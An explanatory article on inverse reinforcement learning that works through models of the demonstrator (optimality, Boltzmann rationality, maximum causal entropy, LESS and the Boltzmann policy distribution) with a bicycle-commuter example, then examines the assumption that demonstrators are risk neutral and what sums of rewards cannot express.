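# Models of the demonstrator in inverse reinforcement learning: Boltzmann rationality, risk sensitivity and the assumption that humans are risk neutral

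## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The reward is easy to write for chess, where it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is harder to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and watching somebody do the job well may be easier than defining success. IRL takes the observed behaviour as data and returns a reward function. The person or agent who supplies the behaviour is called the demonstrator, or the "expert" in much of the literature.

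In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey IRL alongside a field of econometrics that has long inferred preferences from sequences of decisions. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a team estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

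Different wants, beliefs or attitudes to risk can produce the same behaviour. Someone who always carries an umbrella may hate getting wet, may misjudge how often it rains, or may accept a daily nuisance to avoid a small chance of a soaking. To infer a reward from behaviour, an IRL algorithm must therefore assume how wants lead to actions. It usually makes the simple assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally, or nearly so with some randomness, and judges uncertain prospects only by their average reward.

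### A decision problem with two states

A commuter has one bicycle, which each morning is in one of two *states*, sound or worn. The commuter chooses between two *actions*, either riding it or leaving it at a workshop for a service and walking. *Transition probabilities* are the chances of each state tomorrow, given today's state and action. A sound bicycle that is ridden today will be sound or worn tomorrow, each with probability 1/2. A worn bicycle stays worn until a service makes it sound.

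| State | Action | State next morning | Reward | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | ride | sound or worn, 1/2 each | 4 | 6.4 |
| sound | service | sound | 0 | 3.2 |
| worn | ride | worn | 1 | 2.6 |
| worn | service | sound | 0 | 3.2 |

The *discount rate* γ determines how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.5, a reward tomorrow counts half as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after tomorrow counts a quarter as much. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards along one course of events. If the actions on four successive mornings are ride, ride, service and ride, with rewards 4, 4, 0 and 4, the return is 4 + 2 + 0 + 0.5 = 6.5. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

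The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The table shows Q-values for the best policy, which is to ride when the bicycle is sound and have it serviced when it is worn. Under that policy, a worn bicycle has half the value of a sound one, since the service earns nothing today and yields a sound bicycle tomorrow. The value of a sound bicycle is 4 + 0.5 × (the average of the two values). Solving the two equations gives 6.4 for a sound bicycle and 3.2 for a worn one. Riding a worn bicycle earns 1 today, but its Q-value is only 2.6, so a commuter who looks ahead chooses the service, which has a Q-value of 3.2.

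### The inverse problem and its two uses

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as inferring a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the commuter's case, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount rate, and has to infer the rewards from what the commuter does.

People infer a reward either to copy the demonstrator's behaviour or to learn what the demonstrator wants, whether to understand them or to act for them in new situations. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) serves the first purpose. Its policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward, but the paper states that the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is no defect in a machine that only has to perform as well as a skilled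 driver. When the aim is to learn what the demonstrator wants, a wrong reward is a failure even if it produces the right behaviour, so the choice of assumptions about the demonstrator matters far more.

Copying actions directly, without using a reward, can work poorly when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained by a method tied to the original body failed completely. An ant trained with a reward that the researchers had separated from the details of that body developed a new, crawling gait.

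### Behavioural models

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a *behavioural model* as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Given the commuter's rewards, the optimality model returns the policy "ride when sound, service when worn". IRL works in the opposite direction, using f to infer a reward function from a policy.

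A demonstrator with true reward R\* chooses actions by a process g, which produces the policy g(R\*). With unlimited data, a learner observes this policy exactly. If it assumes that the process is f, it looks for a reward R such that f(R) = g(R\*). The model is misspecified if f and g differ, but such an R may well still exist, in which case the model fits the data perfectly.

For example, suppose someone drinks tea on 75 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest. Today's drink has no effect on tomorrow, so the value of each drink is just its reward. Four behavioural models lead to four different estimates of those rewards.

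| Assumed model | Reward of tea minus reward of coffee |
|---|---|
| Always takes the better drink | 0 |
| Noisy choice, β = 1 | 1.10 |
| Noisy choice, β = 2 | 0.55 |
| Drinks the tea a housemate has made on 60% of mornings; noisy choice with β = 1 on the others | −0.51 |

An optimal chooser who takes both drinks must find them equally good, so the difference in reward is 0. In the noisy models (the Boltzmann model, in its simplest form), the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in reward. The odds here are three to one, so their logarithm is 1.10. In the last row, the housemate accounts for 60 of every 100 mornings. That leaves 40 free choices, 15 of tea and 25 of coffee, so the person prefers coffee.

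Suppose the last row is true. A learner that assumes the person chooses freely but noisily every morning, with β = 1, infers that tea is better by 1.10 and reproduces the 75 per cent exactly. Data from another ten thousand mornings would only narrow the estimate around the wrong answer. A wrong β does less harm in this example, because it changes the size of the difference but leaves tea ahead.

### The optimality model

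The first assumption in the field, and the strictest, is that the demonstrator is optimal and so always takes an action with the highest Q-value. This assumption is attractive because it reduces inference to linear inequalities. In every state, the Q-value of the observed action must be at least as high as that of each alternative.

Let u be the commuter's reward for riding a sound bicycle and x the reward for riding a worn one, and keep the reward for a service at 0. Under the observed policy, a sound bicycle is worth 1.6u and a worn one 0.8u. The commuter prefers a service when the bicycle is worn only if x ≤ 0.4u, and prefers to ride when it is sound only if u ≥ 0. The true rewards, (u, x) = (4, 1), satisfy both conditions, but so do (4, −100), under which the commuter would strongly dislike riding a worn bicycle.

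The all-zero reward, (0, 0), is also a solution. If every step earns nothing, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal. Under the optimality model, this reward can therefore explain any behaviour, including that of someone who services a sound bicycle every day.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and proposed choosing the candidate reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. For the commuter, the gaps between chosen and rejected actions in the two states add up to 1.2u − x. If both rewards must lie between −4 and 4, this sum is greatest at u = 4 and x = −4. These values imply that the commuter strongly dislikes riding a worn bicycle, as much as they enjoy riding a sound one, when in fact they mildly like riding the worn one. The rule selects a single reward, but the value of −4 results from the rule and the bounds rather than the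 commuter's behaviour.

Mistakes by the demonstrator cause a different problem. If the commuter services the worn bicycle every time for a year and then rides it once instead, both actions must be optimal in that state, so x must equal 0.4u exactly. Rawat and Rust report Ziebart and colleagues' complaint that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. This complaint helped move the field towards probabilistic models.

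### Rewards that rank policies alike

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doubles the expected return of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying every reward by any positive constant, called *positive scaling*, also preserves the ranking.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a with

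R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, because Φ of a state is added when the agent enters that state and subtracted when the agent leaves it. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and this is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that scaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change may alter it unless one assumes more about the environment.

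Shaping can nevertheless change the apparent motive considerably. If Φ is 4 for a sound bicycle and 0 for a worn one, riding earns 1 on average in either state, servicing a worn bicycle earns 2, and servicing a sound one earns −2. Taken literally, these rewards imply that the person does not care which bicycle they ride but loves having a worn one serviced. The gaps between Q-values are still 3.2 in the sound state and 0.6 in the worn one, so the behaviour is the same.

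The two descriptions lead to different behaviour when the world changes. If the workshop loses its mechanic, a service leaves a worn bicycle worn. Under the true rewards, riding it is now better, at 1 a day against 0 for servicing it. The shaped averages, carried over unchanged, make a useless service every morning look better, at 2 a day against 1 for riding. A shaped reward that still depended on the next state would avoid this error, because a failed service would earn 0. But the old workshop never failed, so the old behaviour contains no information about what a failed service is worth. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee a sound transfer to new transition probabilities.

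Two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and moving reward between the possible next states in a way that keeps the average for each state and action the same. Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and this redistribution. So does behaviour under the maximum causal entropy model, in which the demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping choices random. Either model therefore recovers the correct ranking of policies within the original environment, as long as the model is true.

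Optimal behaviour reveals less, because it shows which policies are best but, outside trivial cases, not how the rest are ranked. For a commuter who starts with a sound bicycle, the pair (4, 1) ranks "always ride" above "always service", and (4, −100) reverses them. This is *partial identifiability*: several rewards fit the same behaviour, and no amount of data singles one out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, there is no need to know which one is right.

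### Belief, risk and noise

A behavioural model contains assumptions about what the demonstrator believes, how they rank options with uncertain outcomes and how closely their choices follow that ranking. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right.

Beliefs enter through the transition probabilities. A commuter with the original rewards might wrongly think that a service does nothing for a worn bicycle, and so ride it every day. An observer who assumes the commuter's beliefs are correct, and takes the other rewards as known, must conclude that riding a worn bicycle earns at least 1.6, when it actually earns 1. Rawat and Rust treat behaviour as the joint product of discount rate, reward and beliefs, and explain why nobody can recover all three from behaviour without further restrictions. In the bicycle problem the policy supplies two numbers, the probability of riding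 in each state, while a full explanation needs four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount rate. Economists often remove some of the unknowns by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Occasionally the reward is obvious and one can solve for beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues did so for professional tennis players by assuming that a server wants only to win the game.

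The Q-value of 6.4 for riding a sound bicycle is the average of 7.2, if the bicycle stays sound, and 5.6, if it wears out. An action certain to be worth 6.4 would have the same Q-value, but a demonstrator who disliked risk would prefer it. All three standard models, including optimality, use such averages, so redistributing reward between next states without changing the average makes no difference to them. For example, they treat a ride with a reward of 4 either way the same as one with equal chances of 8 or 0. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that most work in IRL assumes this risk neutrality, although people are often sensitive to risk.

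Noise is the degree to which choices depart from the demonstrator's ranking of the options, and researchers disagree about what it represents. Econometricians usually attribute it to circumstances that the demonstrator knows and the observer does not, such as an early meeting on the day the commuter rode the worn bicycle. The maximum causal entropy model treats it as a direct preference for randomness, but predicts the same choice probabilities as the econometric account under the distribution usually assumed for the hidden circumstances. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, treats noise as error, so the ride on the worn bicycle would be a mistake rather than the right decision for that morning.

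## The Boltzmann-rational model of choice

The Boltzmann-rational model describes noisy choice with one formula. In state s, the demonstrator takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b)),

where Q\*(s, a) is the Q-value of a under the best policy, and the sum runs over every action b available in s. Physicists use the same expression for the chance of finding a system at a given energy, hence the name. Machine-learning researchers also call it *softmax*, because it favours the largest value without always choosing it. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning.

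The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choice follows value. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 9 and 5.

| β | Action worth 10 | Action worth 9 | Action worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

Only differences between values matter, so adding 100 to all three would not change the probabilities. With β = 1, each extra point of value multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, which makes large mistakes much rarer than small ones. Under a cruder model of error, a person might take the best action 73 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of the others at random. The actions worth 9 and 5 would then each have a 13.5 per cent chance of being chosen.

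### From choices back to rewards

To infer a reward, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the demonstrator's choices with a *prior*, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before the observer has seen any behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The Boltzmann formula gives each factor after the prior, using the Q-values that R implies. The result is a probability for every candidate reward instead of a single answer.

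In the bicycle commuter example, assume the observer knows every reward except x, the reward for riding a worn bicycle, and thinks x = 1 (the truth) and x = −4 equally likely. When the bicycle is worn, servicing it has a Q-value of 3.2 and riding it has a Q-value of x + 1.6. With β = 1, the commuter therefore chooses the service 65 per cent of the time if x = 1 and 99.6 per cent of the time if x = −4. Observing one service raises the probability of x = −4 from 50 to 61 per cent. If the commuter then rides the next time the bicycle is worn, the probability of x = 1 rises to 98 per cent, because the commuter would ride only 0.4 per cent of the time if x = −4. The optimality model would rule out the true value after the same two mornings.

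With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Developers of language models use it to train *reward models*. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts a neural network's scores for responses to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If one response scores one point higher than another and β is 1, the formula implies that people prefer it 73 per cent of the time. The language model then learns to write responses with high scores.

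### The maximum causal entropy model

The Boltzmann formula contains an inconsistency. The demonstrator chooses at random today, yet Q\* is calculated as if they will choose perfectly from tomorrow on. The maximum causal entropy model replaces Q\* with a "soft" Q-function that allows for randomness in later choices as well:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

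P(a | s) = exp(β Q_soft(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived the model with β = 1 and no discount rate. They looked for the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average behaviour and in which each action depends only on what the demonstrator could know at the time. *Entropy*, −Σ p log p, measures the randomness of a choice. It is 0 if one action is certain and 0.69 if two actions are equally likely. V_soft is the average soft Q-value of the chosen action plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice.

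For the commuter, with β = 1, the two models give slightly different predictions.

| State and action | Q\* | Boltzmann | Soft Q | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound, ride | 6.40 | 96.1% | 6.63 | 96.4% |
| sound, service | 3.20 | 3.9% | 3.33 | 3.6% |
| worn, ride | 2.60 | 35.4% | 2.92 | 39.9% |
| worn, service | 3.20 | 64.6% | 3.33 | 60.1% |

The options are closer in value when the bicycle is worn than when it is sound, so the choice carries a larger entropy bonus when the bicycle is worn. Riding a worn bicycle keeps it worn, so this action gains the most from the bonus. If the commuter follows the maximum causal entropy model but an observer assumes the Boltzmann model and knows the other rewards, the observer will estimate x as 1.19 instead of 1 from a service rate of 60.1 per cent.

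The difference can be much larger when some actions leave more choices open than others. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which three equally good routes lead from A to B. At the first junction, a driver either takes route 3 or continues to a second junction, where routes 1 and 2 split. Both options at the first junction have the same Q\*, so the Boltzmann formula gives route 3 a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. A worse route can even be the most probable. If route 3 is worth 10 and the others 10.1, route 3 still gets about 48 per cent and the others about 26 per cent each. When the three routes are equally good, the soft version adds log 2 to the value of continuing to the second junction, because the driver still has two routes to choose from there, and each route gets a probability of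 one third.

In a deterministic environment, the soft model is equivalent to choosing a whole trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(β × return of τ). In many papers, "Boltzmann rationality" refers to this version. Ziebart and colleagues tested it in 2008 on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model's most likely route shared at least 90 per cent of its distance with the driver's own on 53 per cent of 7,403 test trips, compared with 50 per cent for a model based on Q\* and 43 per cent for one that always predicts the fastest route. The trajectory model also gave the drivers' routes nearly three times the probability that the Q\* model did, on a geometric average. The drivers' true rewards were unknown, so these results test only prediction.

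When outcomes are uncertain, the trajectory version favours risky actions, because it gives lucky outcomes extra weight, as if the demonstrator had chosen them. The 2008 method weights each action by the average of exp(return) over the trajectories that may follow it. Suppose the demonstrator can take a certain return of 1 or an even chance of 0 or 2. The expected returns are equal, but with β = 1 the weights are 2.7 and (1 + 7.4)/2 = 4.2, so the model predicts that the demonstrator gambles 61 per cent of the time. The 2008 paper assumes that randomness in the environment has little effect on behaviour. The maximum causal entropy model takes an ordinary average of returns over chance events, so it gives each option a probability of 50 per cent.

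Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also gave a reason to use their model that does not assume the demonstrator prefers to act randomly. Among all predictors that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, theirs has the smallest worst-case log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens. This gives a cautious observer a reason to use the model, but it does not imply anything about how the demonstrator makes decisions.

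### Where the formula comes from

In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, an axiom known as *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In the example with β = 1, a person is 2.7 times as likely to choose the 10 as the 9, whether or not the 5 is on offer. The axiom implies that each option has a positive score and that people choose each option with probability proportional to its score. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that a further assumption is needed to make the score an exponential of the reward.

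That assumption can be quite modest, for example that the odds depend only on the difference between two values. The odds of the 10 over the 9, times the odds of the 9 over the 5, must equal the odds of the 10 over the 5, so under this assumption the odds for differences of 1 and 4 must multiply to the odds for a difference of 5. Among rules that favour better options, only an exponential satisfies this for all differences. With two options there is no such chain, and any rule in which the odds rise with the difference will do. Pitis points out that the axiom therefore does not force the exponential form in the pairwise comparisons used to train reward models.

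Luce meant the axiom to describe human choice. The *random utility* model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, also describes human choice, but in it people never make mistakes. The person always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for circumstances the observer cannot see. If the ε terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, then the choice probabilities from the observer's point of view are exactly softmax, with β = 1/σ, where σ is the scale of the distribution.

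John Rust extended the model to sequences of decisions in 1987. In his version, the person knows that new circumstances will arise tomorrow and that they will be able to respond to them, which makes the future worth more. Rawat and Rust show that this extra value is exactly the entropy bonus. Random utility over time therefore supports the maximum causal entropy formula, not the one with Q\*. Rawat and Rust also see no clear economic reason for people to care about the entropy of their own policy, and with hidden circumstances the model doesn't need to assume that they do.

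People do know things about their mornings that observers do not, but there is much less evidence that the Gumbel distribution is the right one for this hidden information. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and say its main advantage is easy calculation, since a normal distribution does not give such simple formulas. Assuming Gumbel noise does not independently support Luce's axiom either, because John Yellott proved in 1977 that, with independent noise of this kind and at least three options, the axiom holds if and only if the noise is Gumbel. Econometricians also usually assume, again for ease of computation, that the hidden circumstances are unrelated from one day to the next, which is false for a commuter with a week of early meetings.

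Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay (2015) derived softmax from a model of attention in which the decision maker does not know how good the options are and finding out takes effort. If the effort is proportional to the information gained, the best strategy is to investigate only up to a point and accept some mistakes. The resulting choice probabilities are proportional to P₀(a) exp(β Q(a)), where P₀(a) is a baseline probability for each option and 1/β is the effort per unit of information. They reduce to plain softmax when P₀(a) is the same for every option. This plausibly describes someone choosing a sandwich, but IRL is mostly about sequences of decisions, and Rawat and Rust note that the derivation covers a single choice. In a sequence, people learn as they go, so a model would have to keep track of their changing beliefs.

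Pitis's justification is prescriptive. It starts from a conflict between the entropy bonus and the standard theory of rational choice. With values of 10, 9 and 5 and β = 1, the person's choices are worth 9.71 on average, and the entropy bonus of 0.61 brings the soft value to 10.32. In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, however, a lottery is worth the weighted average of its prizes, which leaves no room for a bonus. Pitis's solution is to distinguish *chance*, which the environment imposes, from *choice*, which the agent controls. The averaging rule applies only to chance. Where the agent chooses, two other axioms apply:

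- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. In addition, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- *Monotonicity.* Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never lowers the value of the choice.

With at least three actions, these axioms and standard assumptions about preferences over time hold exactly when the agent follows the softmax policy with soft Q-values. In the example, removing the 9 lowers the soft value from 10.32 to 10.01. The loss of 0.31 equals −log(1 − 0.27), where 0.27 is the probability of choosing the 9.

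The theorem depends mostly on the condition that links an action's probability to the loss from removing it. Pitis acknowledges that this condition is new and strong, and that the axioms assume that being able to choose is valuable. Pitis uses the axioms to say how an agent should choose, in explicit contrast to Luce. IRL requires a description of how the demonstrator actually chooses. The theorem is not evidence that people choose this way, but it helps by showing what they would have to be like if they did.

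The demonstrator behaves identically under both explanations, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help them. Suppose an assistant learns the three values and always picks the option worth 10. If the demonstrator's other choices were errors, the assistant raises their average from 9.71 to 10. If the demonstrator had good reasons for those choices that the assistant cannot see, their average was already 10.32, and the assistant lowers it to 10.

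### Options that resemble each other

When a demonstrator chooses between actions worth 10 and 9, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the 10. Adding an exact copy of the action worth 9 lowers that chance to 58 per cent, even though the copy offers nothing new. Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, and it later became known as the red bus/blue bus problem. If half of a city's red buses are painted blue, the formula predicts that some drivers will switch to the bus.

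Pitis gives an example with a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. Softmax gives 91 per cent of the probability to the paraphrases and 9 per cent to the distinct response. The problem also affects reward models. Pitis cites Xu and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that Bradley–Terry training can misrank responses when one category contains many near-duplicates.

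Physical movement makes near-duplicates unavoidable, since a robot arm can reach a cup along a continuum of slightly different paths. Bobu and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, itself included:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ_τ′ similarity(τ, τ′).

When the option with reward 9 is copied exactly, the denominator doubles for both versions, so each gets half the weight and the probability of choosing the option with reward 10 returns to 73 per cent. Bobu and colleagues call the model LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

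An experiment compared LESS with the Boltzmann model on 77 people who chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, while LESS predicted no change. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from that of LESS. With only 37 people, the test cannot show that LESS is exactly right, and people favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

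The choice of model also affects what an observer infers. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives, because good alternatives increase the denominator and make the observed path seem less informative. The same observer learns too much from a demonstration with few similar alternatives. In simulations with eight reward functions and 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was better when the observer assumed the model that had produced the data. Neither model was better in general, so the case for LESS depends on whether people choose the way it assumes.

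Bobu and colleagues then asked twelve people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. An observer cannot list every possible path, so it has to work with a sample. In the laptop task, with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths and a single demonstration, LESS gave more consistent inferences across samples than the Boltzmann model did. When all twelve demonstrations were pooled, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The true rewards were unknown, so these results do not show which model was more accurate. LESS also needs someone to decide which features make two paths similar, and a poor choice can bring the original problem back.

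### Errors that people repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object to another of the model's assumptions, that errors are independent. In their example, a person can walk to work by several routes and takes a slightly longer one four days running. If the observer already knows the rewards, those four days don't change the Boltzmann model's prediction for the fifth. With three routes valued at 10, 9 and 5, the model gives four consecutive choices of the second-best route a probability of about 0.5 per cent, yet on the fifth day it still gives the best route a probability of 73 per cent. Most people would bet on the longer route, because habits persist.

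Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of separate actions or trajectories:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. The demonstrator draws a policy once and then sticks to it, so each observed action is evidence about later ones. In the simplest case, the only policies are three fixed habits worth 10, 9 and 5. The forecast for the first day is the usual 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent, but a single day on the second route settles the matter. The full model also includes policies that mix actions, and so learns more gradually. Such policies are too numerous to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate them.

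Their main test used *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Laidlaw and Dragan predicted each move that real players made in three kitchen layouts. In all three, the Boltzmann model was no more accurate than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games, though it needed no human data beyond the episode in progress, which lasted less than three minutes.

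Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to work with each model of a human player, and paired them with a simulated player built from real games. Partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but giving them a memory of the human's earlier moves made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may simply be hard to train, but it remains unclear how much of the benefit came from adapting to individual habits.

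In these tests the researchers knew the reward, and they left reward inference to later work. When the reward is unknown, a repeated choice may reflect either a habit or a preference, and an observer who ignores habits can become far too confident about what someone wants. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that route A is worth 10 and route B 9, or the reverse. The person takes A four days running. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model treats these as four independent pieces of evidence, and the probability that A is better rises to 98 per cent. If the person chose A once and then repeated it out of habit, the four days contain only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 73 per cent.

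### The size of β and the size of the reward

Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged. Values of 10, 9 and 5 with β = 0.1 give probabilities of 40, 36 and 24 per cent, as do values of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 with β = 1. No amount of this behaviour can show whether the demonstrator is careless about large differences in value or careful about small ones. In both the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the reward from choices. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes that scale.

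For a single demonstrator with a constant β, an observer can often set β to 1 without harm, since scaling a reward does not change how it ranks policies. Fixing the level of the rewards is riskier. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the common practice of assuming a value for one reference action in each state, such as zero for an outside option. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give false predictions in a new environment.

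Comparing rewards between people is harder. If one person chooses the better of two meals 90 per cent of the time and another does so 60 per cent, the first may care more about food or may make fewer mistakes. In either case, an observer who adds up their inferred rewards to choose a shared meal will give the first person's taste more weight. Outside information can fix the scale. If the observer knows that one action is worth exactly two points more than another, they can calculate β from the odds between the two and use it to find the size of the other rewards, as long as β does not vary from choice to choice.

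### Noise and risk

The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models add noise to the demonstrator's choices but remain risk neutral. Offered a certain reward of 10 or an even chance of 20 or 0, the demonstrator picks each half the time at every β. Lowering β makes the demonstrator less consistent, but no more cautious. If a person takes the certain 10 nine times out of ten, an observer who assumes β = 1 has to attribute this to the reward, and concludes that the certain option is worth 2.2 points more than the gamble.

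## What it means to assume that people are risk neutral

A demonstrator is risk neutral if they rank uncertain prospects by expected return alone. Given two policies π₁ and π₂, they prefer π₁ exactly when

E[G | π₁] > E[G | π₂],

where G is the return. The spread of possible returns and the badness of the worst one matter only through the average. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has an expected return of 5.5, so a risk-neutral demonstrator prefers it, although many people would rather have the 5.

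Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that, like the three standard models, models in which the demonstrator is only close to optimal or is optimal within constraints also assume risk neutrality. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) place this assumption within a wider family in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*. They define a *risk measure* as a function that turns an uncertain cost into one number, such as the expected value or the largest possible cost.

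### Neutral about money, utility or reward

Whether someone is risk neutral depends on which quantity they average. A person who is risk neutral about money would choose an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing over a certain $900,000, because the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. Skalse and Abate observe that most people would take the certain sum, because $2,000,000 is less than twice as good as $900,000.

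Von Neumann and Morgenstern found a way to measure how good each outcome is. Their theorem rests on four axioms about a person's preferences between lotteries, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) restate in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*:

- *Completeness.* The person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
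- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in their ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.

A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when the expected value of some utility function ranks every lottery as the person does. We can choose the function's zero and unit freely, but nothing else about it. In the example, we can give $2,000,000 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0. If the person finds the certain $900,000 just as good as a 67 per cent chance of $2,000,000, then $900,000 has a utility of 0.67. The even gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the person turns it down.

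This person is risk averse about money but risk neutral about utility. The second description is not very informative, since it applies to everyone who satisfies the axioms.

The assumption that people are risk neutral about reward excludes much more in sequences of choices, which IRL usually deals with, than in a single choice. For a single choice with a separate reward for each outcome, an IRL researcher could defend the assumption by letting the unknown reward be a curved function of money. The demonstrator can then be both cautious about money and risk neutral about reward. This works for anyone who satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, so the assumption excludes only people who violate them, as many do in the choice problems that Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg devised.

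### What a sum of rewards cannot express

IRL assigns a reward to each step and adds the rewards up. Suppose the reward for a payment is the square root of the amount, which fits the 67 per cent above. A demonstrator with this reward is cautious in gambles over a single payment. Ignoring discounting, they also value two payments of $50 at 14.1 and one payment of $120 at 11.0, so they would give up $20 to receive their money in two parts. Someone who is cautious only about their total earnings would not.

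Skalse and Abate prove that side effects of this kind are unavoidable. If two reward functions rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount rate γ is at least 0.5, then one return is always a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so the two functions also rank all gambles alike. A new reward that makes the demonstrator more cautious must therefore also change the ranking of some sequences that involve no chance.

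The proof writes the return as a weighted sum of the rewards for each kind of step, where each weight is the sum of the discount factors at the times that kind of step occurs. If γ is at least 0.5, a sequence made of two kinds of step can split the total weight between them in any proportion, depending on when each kind occurs. Two reward functions that rank all such mixtures alike must agree on how much of one step makes up for another, so they can differ only in scale and zero point. The condition on γ is mild, since researchers typically set it to 0.9 or more. The theorem rules out the standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic) when applied to the total return.

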